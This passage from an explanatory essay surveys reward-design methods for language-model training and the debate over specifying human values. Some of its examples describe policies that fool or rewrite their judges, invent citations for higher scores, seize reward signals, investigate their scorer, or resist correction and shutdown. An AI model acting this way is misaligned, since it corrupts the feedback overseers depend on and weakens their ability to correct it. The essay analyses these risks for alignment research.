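| None | 0.580 | 0.304 | 0.189 |
| PPO on the sum | 0.676 | 0.292 | 0.146 |
| DPO with separate heads | 0.639 | 0.369 | 0.248 |

PPO on the sum improved helpfulness and worsened the other two values. But two other DPO methods in the same comparison also improved all three, so the choice of algorithm may explain part of the difference.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), who work mainly at NVIDIA, found in *GDPO* that GRPO can give the same advantages to different reward totals. In a group of two answers, any gap between the totals gives advantages of −1 and 1. If one answer earns neither of two yes-or-no rewards, the other gets the same advantage whether it earns one or both. Liu and colleagues instead normalize each reward separately and then add the results, so the advantages become −2 and 2 when one answer earns both rewards and the other earns neither.

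Separate normalization also determines how much one reward counts against another, sometimes with strange results. Suppose answer A gets 1 for accuracy and 0.50 for tone, while answer B gets 0 and 0.51. With a plain sum, A scores 1.50 and B scores 0.51. After separate normalization, A has 1 for accuracy and −1 for tone, and B has the reverse. Both totals are now zero, because B's lead of 0.01 in tone counts as much as A's lead of a full point in accuracy.

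Liu and colleagues tested their method on maths problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter policy on AIME, a hard maths competition.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Rewards added, then normalized | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Rewards normalized, then added | 53.1% | 0.2% |
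| The same, with length rewarded only when the answer is correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Keeping an answer short is much easier than solving the problem, so policies tended to maximize the length reward first, which sometimes reduced accuracy. Cutting the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. The weights would therefore have given a developer a poor idea of the trade-off the policy would make. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better, but that is also a decision about priorities, and it still produces one number per answer.

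### Learning from written critiques

Written feedback can distinguish an answer that is correct but repetitive from one that is concise but full of typos, even if both would score 0.8. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy on the feedback itself. The policy writes answers, GPT-5-nano writes a critique of each, and the policy learns to reproduce each answer when given the prompt and that answer's critique. Bad answers are useful because the policy learns which kinds of answer attract which criticisms. To get a good answer, the user puts praise before the prompt, such as saying that the reasoning is clear and the conclusion correct.

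The policy learned to respond to this feedback. It solved 68.5% of 500 maths problems when the prompt began with praise and 17.1% when it began with harsh criticism. In a second stage, the policy repeatedly answered prompts that began with praise, received new critiques and trained on those. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks rose from 27.0% for the original model to 38.7%. GRPO reached 38.4% using numerical grades from the same critic.

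Critiques therefore worked about as well as scores on these tasks, but the method still relied on numbers. Luo and colleagues used the critic's numerical grades to decide which critiques counted as praise. In the first stage, they also selected one correct and one incorrect answer per prompt, which requires a way to check answers.

The connection with scores is also mathematical. They show that the ideal policy under their method maximizes

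average log p(praise | prompt, answer) − KL divergence from the original policy

Putting praise in front of the prompt is equivalent to optimizing an ordinary scalar objective in which an answer's reward is the log-probability that the critic will praise it. Suppose the original policy is equally likely to write answers A and B, and the critic would praise A 80% of the time and B 20%. With praise in front of the prompt, the ideal policy writes A 80% of the time. So does the ideal policy under reinforcement learning with a reward of log 0.8 for A, log 0.2 for B, and a KL penalty of weight 1.

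The second stage applies more optimization pressure. If each round fits the new critiques perfectly and uses the same praise, A's share rises from 80% to 94% after one round and 98.5% after two. This is good if A deserves the praise, but A's share rises just as quickly if A is a bluff that fools the critic.

A similar loop appeared in the experiments when the praise mentioned conciseness. Answers became shorter during training and the loss became unstable, probably because short answers earned praise for brevity and training on them produced even shorter ones. Removing feedback about length stopped the answers from getting shorter.

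Luo and colleagues suggest that their method avoids reward hacking, because its accuracy remained high while the critic's numerical grades for its answers stayed below those for GRPO's. But GRPO was almost as accurate, so the comparison doesn't show that GRPO's higher grades came from hacking. The experiment also used maths problems, which have checkable answers, rather than tasks where a critic is easier to mislead.

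*Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) uses critiques to refine an agent's actions, then trains the agent's policy to take the refined actions directly. One language model, with different prompts, acts as both policy and critic. A critique can describe an improvement that none of the policy's own attempts contained, which a score can't do. But if the critic misses a flaw, such as an unsupported claim, the refined version may still contain it.

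### Lowering uncertain scores

A judge could also report how sure it is. A common way to estimate this is to train several reward models, called an *ensemble*, and see how much their scores differ. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several existing ways to combine these scores are special or limiting cases of

effective score = −β log(average of exp(−r/β))

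where r is a single model's score and the average runs over the ensemble. A large β gives roughly the ordinary average, while a β near zero gives roughly the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula equals their average minus their variance divided by 2β.

Suppose ten reward models score two answers, one suspicious and one plain. The suspicious answer gets a 5 from eight models and a 0 from the other two, so its scores have a mean of 4 and a variance of 4. The plain answer gets a 3 from all ten.

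| Rule | Suspicious answer | Plain answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 4 | 3 |
| Average minus half the variance | 2 | 3 |
| Full formula, β = 1 | 1.6 | 3 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 3 |

Averaging gives the suspicious answer a higher score than the plain one, while the other rules score the plain one higher. Two models that disagree with the other eight can therefore protect the policy from an error those eight share. Under every rule, the policy still receives only one number per answer.

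The rule and the value of β determine how cautious the policy will be. With β at 0.25, the variance rule scores the suspicious answer at −4, lower than any of the ten models scored it, while the full formula scores it at 0.4. The same derivation with the signs reversed raises the score of an uncertain answer, which Hahami and colleagues describe as the natural result when robustness is not a concern. A developer who lowers the score instead has decided that overrating a bad answer is worse than missing a good one, since uncertainty alone doesn't determine whether the score should go up or down.

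The paper is theoretical and has no experiments. It notes that the members of an ensemble can fail in the same way. If all ten models reward an invented citation equally, the variance of their scores is zero and the answer keeps its full score. Small ensembles also give poor estimates of disagreement. With five models and normally distributed scores, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71% of the true variance.

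*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates uncertainty with a single reward model. In one example, a prompt asked for a brief, practical tip. Of the four answers, a good one scored 8, while a padded one full of bold text and buzzwords scored 20, which raised the average to 9. The good answer therefore got an advantage of −0.15 and the padded one got 1.66, so GRPO would have discouraged the only answer that followed the instruction well.

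One group of researchers uses a reward model that predicts a range of possible scores for each answer, and gives answers with wide ranges less influence on the update. They adjust the ranges on held-out examples so that a chosen share of the ranges contain the correct score. They report less reward hacking than with standard GRPO on three datasets. However, the guarantee that this share will hold for new answers assumes that they come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. The guarantee therefore weakens as training changes the policy's answers, which is also when the developer most needs it.

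Developers can also exclude answers with uncertain scores from training. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for evaluating reward models that estimate their uncertainty, mentions this option alongside penalties. The policy then avoids learning from scores that may be wrong, but it also learns nothing from good answers of an unfamiliar kind.

### Trade-offs at the update

Keeping several rewards apart delays the moment when an algorithm must combine them. Suppose it computes a separate advantage A_k for each of K objectives, with a weight w_k. For an answer y to a prompt x, the combined update is

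w₁A₁∇ log π(y | x) + … + w_K A_K∇ log π(y | x) = (w₁A₁ + … + w_K A_K) ∇ log π(y | x)

The sum in brackets is one number, and every objective moves the policy's parameters along the same line, ∇ log π(y | x), because each one makes the policy either more or less likely to write this answer.

Suppose a reply about ibuprofen has an advantage of 1 for helpfulness and −1 for caution. With equal weights, the two cancel and the reply has no effect on training. With weights of 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.4 for caution, the combined advantage is 0.2, so similar replies become more likely. With the weights reversed, they become less likely. The weights matter less when one answer is better in every respect, but someone still has to decide how to weigh the objectives when they conflict.

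*Beyond Compromise* (2026) computes a separate advantage for each objective at every token and resolves conflicts with a negotiation rule. Unlike a fixed sum, such a rule can change the weights from one update to the next. But if it works by weighting the separate updates, each token still gets one number. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) describes conflicts among objectives as an unsolved problem for this kind of training.

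The methods differ in what people can inspect. With separate rewards, as with rubric criteria, a developer can see that a reply gained reward for helpfulness and lost it for caution, and can change the weights. Li and colleagues' adjusted scores are harder to audit because they depend on the rest of the group. In the worked example, B scores 0.5 when the policy also happens to write A, and 0 if B has no similar neighbour. A critique is easy to read, but Luo and colleagues' training doesn't record which sentence changed the policy.

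They also differ in who makes the trade-off. In *One Model for All* (2026), the prompt begins with a list of numbers for how much the user wants of each quality, and training teaches one policy to produce answers whose separate rewards match the list. A user can then change the balance without retraining, one of the benefits Vamplew and colleagues hoped explicit objectives would bring. The developer still decides which qualities are on the list and whether a user asking about drug interactions may set caution to zero.

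## Does a model that judges well solve the problem of specifying human values?

Separate rewards, written critiques and penalties for uncertainty all rely on a judge that can tell good answers from bad ones. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 could already make such judgments about human values in general, roughly as well as an ordinary person. If he is right, a single number can be more than a crude stand-in for human values when it comes from a model that judges them well.

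### Asking a model what is good

Older writing on AI risk treated specifying human values as very hard. An influential example is *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The essay describes a device that brings about any outcome its user can describe in physical terms. If the user's mother is inside a burning building and the user asks for her to be far from its centre, the device could satisfy the request with an explosion that throws her out. Adding that she must be alive doesn't rule out terrible burns. Each new condition leaves out something else the user cares about. Yudkowsky concludes that a full description of one person's judgments would be finite but long.

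Barnett thinks developers no longer have to write this description. GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions, and it usually did what users meant even when their words were imprecise. A developer could therefore describe an outcome to a later model, ask how good it is, and use the reply as a "human value function". Barnett's standard was an ordinary person's judgment, and he expected models that also handle images to meet it soon.

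He distinguishes this function from understanding. A model could understand human values in detail and still be useless as a judge if it lied about them or refused to answer. Anyone could get GPT-4's judgments from its output by asking, unlike the information that Mukherjee and Sitaram needed probes to recover.

### What Barnett did not claim

Many readers thought Barnett was claiming more than this. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, meaning that those values determine what it tries to bring about. He also did not claim that MIRI had expected advanced AI to misunderstand people, and he later added a warning at the top of the article against reading him that way.

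Barnett's argument separates what researchers often call outer alignment, specifying an objective that matches what people want, from inner alignment, getting a trained system to pursue that objective. He claimed that MIRI had once treated both as hard and that only outer alignment now looked easier. A year later he conceded that careless wording had invited misreadings, but he stood by the argument.

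Both sides can cite the older texts. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in a 2016 paper that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he used Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom as a fairly realistic picture of a badly specified objective, since it floods a room because Mickey told it only to fill a cauldron. But he also warned in the 2016 paper's abstract that a machine could understand its designers' intentions and still not act on them.

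Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, replied in the comments that he didn't think MIRI had ever considered a function like Barnett's an important part of the problem. Barnett pointed to an older article, which he attributed to Yudkowsky, about a function that would take a complete physical description of the universe and return that universe's true value. According to that article, such a function would probably solve the whole problem. This partly supports Barnett's reading, but a function that returns the true value of any possible universe would have to do far more than one that matches an ordinary person's answers.

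### Understanding a value and pursuing it

Yudkowsky replied in the thread that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thinks prediction is straightforward in theory, but shaping a system's preferences is hard. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because developers have to get those values into the system's preferences, and mistakes are more likely with a complicated target than a simple one. He compares progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would be useful if anyone could build the machine. He drew the same distinction between prediction and preferences in a note he later added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*.

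Barnett answers that a callable function makes the target simple. The AI then has to care only about the function's output, and a developer can connect the function to the AI directly. He accepts another participant's summary that a program can now point to roughly human values with a short instruction to call GPT and ask what is good.

One reply pointed out that an instruction to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers would be just as short, and nobody thinks that would solve alignment. Another participant objected that a person on the phone would be slow and would lack context. That is a real advantage for the model, since reinforcement learning may need millions of verdicts, but being easier to consult doesn't make its verdicts safer to optimize.

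Yudkowsky also disputes, in the comments on his essay, that anyone can connect a function to an AI directly. The function has to be something physical, such as a person who presses a button when the outcome is good. A capable AI that experimented would discover that drugging the person or seizing the button also produces the signal. If the judge were a language model, the equivalent would be altering the software that runs the model.

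Another comment there questions whether complexity matters to the argument. If specifying human values takes N bits, a system that acquired N-bit values at random would match them with a probability of 1 in 2ᴺ. At 30 bits, enough for about four letters of plain text, that is less than one in a billion. Chance would therefore almost never produce human values even if they were much simpler. On this view, the whole difficulty is getting a chosen function to control the AI's behaviour, and a short description of the function does little to reduce that difficulty.

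### How good the function has to be

Soares replies in the thread that the hard part of specifying values is finding concepts that are "robustly worth optimizing for", not working out that someone should call an ambulance if Alice is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. In his view, good answers to any number of ethical dilemmas don't identify such concepts, and an ordinary person can't state one directly either, at least not in a form suitable for a superintelligence.

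Soares does think that careful people could identify a good future indirectly, by specifying a process for working out what it is instead of describing it. Yudkowsky proposed one such process, *coherent extrapolated volition*, which is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. If this approach works, Soares thinks that specifying values isn't all that hard and that most of the difficulty lies in getting an AI to aim at any chosen goal. His position is closer to Barnett's than the tone of their exchange suggests, because both expect a short pointer to human values to replace much of a full description.

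They differ over what the pointer should point to. Soares expects significantly worse results from asking what a language model's imitation of a human would want than from asking what a careful human would want. Small flaws in how the imitation reflects could compound into large differences in its conclusions.

Barnett asked whether MIRI was demanding superhuman morality, and whether a very moral and intelligent person who gained godlike powers would destroy the world. One commenter answered "probably yes" to the second question, reasoning that different roles require different virtues, so a good neighbour might make a poor judge or general, and that people have little experience of what makes a good all-powerful ruler. He thought that someone moral and intelligent enough would not destroy the world, but he was unsure how moral and intelligent that person would have to be.

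Barnett also pointed out that Yudkowsky has recommended enhancing human intelligence before building superhuman AI, even though enhanced people would start with ordinary human morals. Yudkowsky has also said that he would count alignment as successful if the AI merely didn't kill everyone. These are good reasons not to demand a perfect judge, but they are less helpful on the question of transfer, because an enhanced person's values already guide her actions, while a judge's verdicts have to produce values in a second system through training.

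### Approval as a proxy

One objection is that a model doesn't solve the problem even if its answers are as good as a person's. Developers train chatbots partly on human approval, so a chatbot's opinion of an outcome may be closer to a prediction of what people would approve of than to a measure of the outcome's value. In that case, the chatbot's judgment is still a proxy. A commenter who found the other MIRI replies unconvincing considered this the strongest one.

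Soares recalled a test from Yudkowsky that separates approval from value. Suppose an AI is unsure whether its training rewards what people value or what they approve of. It could construct an outcome that looks wonderful to people but is bad, and see how they rate it. If they rate it highly, the training rewards approval. The invented refusals that gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 graded highly were a small, unplanned version of this test.

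Barnett accepts part of the objection. He expects that optimizing a human-level specification to an extreme could expose strange errors, and that developers will still need *scalable oversight*, meaning ways to supervise systems whose work people can't easily check. He is more optimistic about achieving it because evaluating an answer is usually easier than producing one, and because models that are not agents can help developers check the work of those that are. He also suggests that millions of human-level AIs with good values could help with the problems that superhuman systems pose. He thought a strategy along these lines had a better than 50% chance of working to his satisfaction.

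The invented refusals are a reason to limit this optimism. A person who had asked for an essay would have seen the problem at once, but both large models missed it. However, no person checked the answers during that training, and Barnett's proposal includes more supervision.

David Krueger, an AI researcher, raised a related worry that an AI whose values differ slightly from ours might be safe as a chatbot but dangerous as a robot, because a robot has many more ways to act on the difference. Another commenter doubted that text leaves out much of human value. Both could be right, since a judge can understand outcomes equally well in text and in the physical world, while the policy has more opportunities to exploit the judge's mistakes in the physical world.

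### Three goals that earn the same score

Barnett also needs to explain what the policy ends up pursuing. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, asked him in the thread which goal he had in mind. A policy could aim for high scores from the judge, for the scores the judge would give if nobody had interfered with it, or for outcomes that are actually good for people. The table compares these three goals in a case where the policy knows a phrase that makes the judge give top marks to a harmful answer and can also rewrite the judge's software.

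| Policy's goal | Uses the phrase | Rewrites the judge |
|---|---|---|
| High scores, however obtained | Yes | Yes |
| High scores from an unaltered judge | Yes | No |
| Outcomes that are good for people | No | No |

Barnett chose the goal in the middle row. Kokotajlo thought it plausible that this might be enough for safety but was sceptical, because such a policy would use the phrase as soon as it learned of it, perhaps from a research paper it read long after training. The policy would still write the harmful answer even if the judge's verdicts on ordinary outcomes were excellent.

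### Turner's case against robust judges

A policy with either of the goals in the first two rows has reason to search for the judge's errors. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argues in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022) that developers shouldn't aim for such a policy. He criticizes plans to find a judge whose scores stay accurate under any amount of optimization and then train a policy to care only about those scores. In his view, such a judge is extremely hard to build and unnecessary.

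His running example is an AI that should make diamonds. Suppose the judge predicts how many diamonds a very intelligent person would expect from a given plan. A policy that optimizes only this prediction, rather than the number of diamonds, would choose a plan that tricks the person into expecting a trillion diamonds over one that would really make a million. Making the policy more faithful to the score doesn't help, because being faithful to the score requires searching for overrated plans.

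Turner proposes instead that scores shape the policy during training without becoming its goal. The update rule for reinforcement learning is consistent with this, because the policy needn't receive the score as an input or represent it internally. A high score strengthens whatever computation led to the answer. Turner concludes that reward shapes a system's values, and that the claim that the system wants reward needs separate evidence.

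Two policies might both tell the user with the ibuprofen question to ask a pharmacist. One does so because it represents a danger to her, and that representation makes a cautious reply more likely. The other does so because it predicts that the judge rewards such replies. As long as the judge is accurate, the two policies write the same replies and get the same scores. But suppose the judge gives 9 to a reply with an invented citation and 7 to an honest one. The score-predicting policy then invents the citation, while the other policy, if training has stopped, writes the honest reply.

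Continued training can corrupt the well-meaning policy too. If it accidentally invents a citation once in every 1,000 answers, it will do so about eight times over 1,000 prompts with eight answers each. Those answers score higher than the honest answers to the same prompts, so training makes them more common. If it invents a citation only once in ten million answers, the chance of even one appearing among those 8,000 answers is below 0.1%. Lyu and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this, since their policy did not learn tricks it almost never tried. A policy with good values might therefore avoid some of a judge's errors because it never acts in ways that would reveal them.

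Turner also argues that a policy's values don't have to be sound in every situation. He describes a man who is kind except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive towards his wife. If the man knows this and isn't already there, his better motives will lead him to stay away. An AI that could foresee its own failures might similarly avoid them, whereas a policy that aimed for a high score would seek out situations in which its judge fails.

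### Replies to Turner

Critics object that Turner replaces one risk with another. A score-seeking policy might trick the judge, while a value-shaped policy might have learned values slightly different from the intended ones. Either policy could cause great harm in a capable system. A developer has to compare the two risks to choose between the designs, and critics say Turner examines mainly the first.

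Turner answers that the designs differ even when everything goes as planned. A policy that cares about diamonds makes diamonds, while one that cares about a judge's score may still produce plans that fool the judge, even if the judge cares about diamonds. This is a strong point about the goals themselves, but developers would still need a way to make sure that training produces the goal they want.

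Another critic questions the claim that a reflective AI will protect its values from misleading inputs, because the AI decides which inputs are misleading. It might see something its designers would call an exploit as a brilliant and unusual way of achieving its goals. The holiday-home example assumes that the man already regards his behaviour there as wrong.

There is also a practical objection that searching through many plans and keeping the one with the highest score is effective, so someone will probably build systems that do it. Turner says he opposes only planning that tries to maximize a judge's output. A system that considers two or three plans, each produced by decent values, is very different from one that searches all possible plans for the highest score. Critics accept the difference but ask what guarantees that the two or three plans are safe.

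A developer can't tell from the training score alone which kind of policy they have. One participant in the thread argued that as models understand the world better, human values become easier for training to pick out, but so does every other goal. The result depends on how easily training finds the intended goal compared with rival goals that earn the same score. A better judge makes training more likely to find the intended goal only where it scores the rivals lower.

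### What the argument against scalar objectives needs

Training can exploit a score even if the policy doesn't aim for high scores. It is enough that training or selection favours high-scoring answers, including those scored highly by mistake. In best-of-n sampling, the software searches for high-scoring answers, and the policy may have no goals at all. A policy can also learn to invent rules because doing so earned high grades, without knowing that a judge exists. Turner's distinction therefore doesn't undermine the experimental results on reward hacking.

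Claims about what happens after training need more support, because they depend on what the policy has learned. A policy that has merely acquired a bad habit will repeat it in similar situations, whereas one that aims for the score could look for exploits that training never rewarded or interfere with the judge. The interest in the scorer that METR reported in the Hugging Face attack suggests that this behaviour is possible in practice. But a single incident can't establish how common such aims are, and an agent can investigate its scorer for reasons other than wanting a high score for its own sake.

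People disagree about whether anyone can tell if current models have human preferences or only predict them. A commenter in the thread asked what evidence supports the confident claim that GPT-4 only predicts them. Vojtěch Kovařík, who shares much of MIRI's outlook, answered that current models do care about people's preferences, but he was concerned about whether more powerful systems would care *robustly*. He meant that they would have no competing goals, and that their values would carry over correctly to new situations and survive much stronger optimization.

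### When a small error stays small

Whether a slightly wrong judge leads to catastrophe depends partly on what "slightly" means. Suppose the judge's score differs from the true value by at most ε for every possible answer. Let y* be the answer with the highest true value and ŷ the answer with the highest score. Then

true value of ŷ ≥ score of ŷ − ε ≥ score of y* − ε ≥ true value of y* − 2ε

If a judge's scores are never off by more than ε, even a perfect search for the highest score loses at most 2ε. On a ten-point scale, a maximum error of 0.2 limits the loss to 0.4 points, however powerful the optimization.

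This argument supports a bounded loss only if ε limits the judge's error on every answer the policy could find. The judge in the earlier example, which overrated one worthless answer in 1,000, had a tiny average error but an ε as large as the scale. Barnett's evidence that GPT-4 answers ethical questions well is about typical cases, so it supports a small average error much better than a small maximum error.

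Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile because losing any one of several elements would remove almost all the value, which makes some errors far worse than others. For example, if a future lost only boredom, its inhabitants might replay one excellent experience forever, and if it lost only consciousness, it could be full of activity that nobody experiences.

A small model shows when this would be true. Suppose an optimizer divides one unit of resources between two goods, with amounts a and b, and the true value is 4ab. The value is highest, at 1, when each good gets half. The judge instead scores the result as aʷb¹⁻ʷ, where w is the weight on the first good. This score is highest when a = w.

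| Weight the judge puts on the first good | Amounts chosen | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.96 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.64 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 |

Even with a perfect optimizer, a moderate mistake in the weights loses only 4% of the value, while leaving out one of the goods loses all of it. The loss is total only because the true value is a product, so neither good can make up for the absence of the other. If the true value were the sum of the square roots of the two amounts, leaving out the second good would still preserve 71% of the best possible value. The dispute over fragility is largely about which formula is closer to human values.

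A language model judge has a real advantage here over a handwritten formula. Because it has learned from a vast amount of human writing, it probably represents boredom, consciousness and burns, and it will usually list them when prompted. But these considerations matter only if they affect the score, and they may be left out of it or count for too little, as when the machine-written rubrics gave little weight to avoiding mistakes.

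### Whether errors correct themselves

A second dispute is over whether a system whose values are mostly right will acquire the rest. Bensinger argues that contact with reality corrects false beliefs but not wrong preferences. An AI that misunderstands chemistry will make wrong predictions, and the flaw will probably hurt its performance in other subjects, but an AI that cares too little about human welfare can be just as good at chemistry. So general training pushes a system towards all the skills it lacks, while no similar pressure makes a system with half of human values acquire the other half.

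The pseudonymous critic 1a3orn replied that developers control how much pressure training puts on a system's preferences. If they reward good behaviour in half of all training examples, wrong preferences will reduce the system's reward as much as wrong facts do. A policy that has learned never to lie, for instance, will lose reward in a case where lying would save someone from the Nazis, and will learn the exception. The system learns coarse values before finer ones, much as a simulated robot learns to stumble forwards before it learns to walk.

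This reply is persuasive when the judge recognizes the better answer. Training can then make a policy's values far more refined than any rule a developer could write. But training can't correct an error that the judge shares, since the policy gets no penalty for it and may even get a reward. Bensinger points out that a policy also can't learn from some mistakes, because nobody can give a low score to an action that has destroyed the world.

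How much power an AI system has also matters, as Marklund and colleagues' energy grid example showed. Barnett is mainly optimistic about human-level systems under supervision, while Soares warns about a superintelligence with nobody left to overrule it. They therefore disagree partly about whether people will gain experience with weaker systems in time, and whether it will carry over to stronger ones.

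### Aiming for something easier than human values

Some people on both sides would prefer a target that can tolerate mistakes, such as *corrigibility*, a disposition to accept correction and shutdown. Bensinger bets that corrigibility takes many fewer bits to specify than the values of a trustworthy human, which in turn take many fewer than coherent extrapolated volition. He still considers corrigibility hard to achieve, because training for competence and efficiency works against a willingness to be stopped.

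Participants in the thread disagreed about whether language models help specify human values. One argued that a model's picture of how people talk about morality is a poor thing to put in charge of a superintelligence, and that the concepts developers should aim for, such as corrigibility and low impact, aren't ordinary human values and so are missing from the training data. Another replied that models can learn these concepts from written discussions of them, and that corrigibility is mostly an elaboration of continuing to do what certain people say. A model can certainly learn a concept from discussions of it, but it is harder to say whether a judge can recognize corrigible behaviour in a system much more capable than itself.

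*From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility* holds that nobody yet knows how hard alignment is, and uses the researcher Geoffrey Irving's names for two possibilities. The world might be "Adversaria", where optimization keeps finding the gaps in whatever people specify, or "Basinland", where getting close to a safe target is enough. The article's first part looks for gaps that no method can avoid. It treats alignment as a communication problem in which agents must agree on a set of objectives to within an error ε, with only a small probability δ of failing. It assumes the agents have prior beliefs, which may differ, but assumes nothing about neural networks or how rewards are learned. The second part proposes corrigibility as a Basinland target.

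Corrigibility would limit the harm from a judge's mistake. Suppose an error causes one unit of harm per day and people notice it after 30 days. If the system lets them correct it, the total harm is 30 units. If the system resists, the harm continues for as long as it can keep them from interfering. Limiting the harm this way still depends on people noticing the error, which is least likely when the error makes bad results look good.
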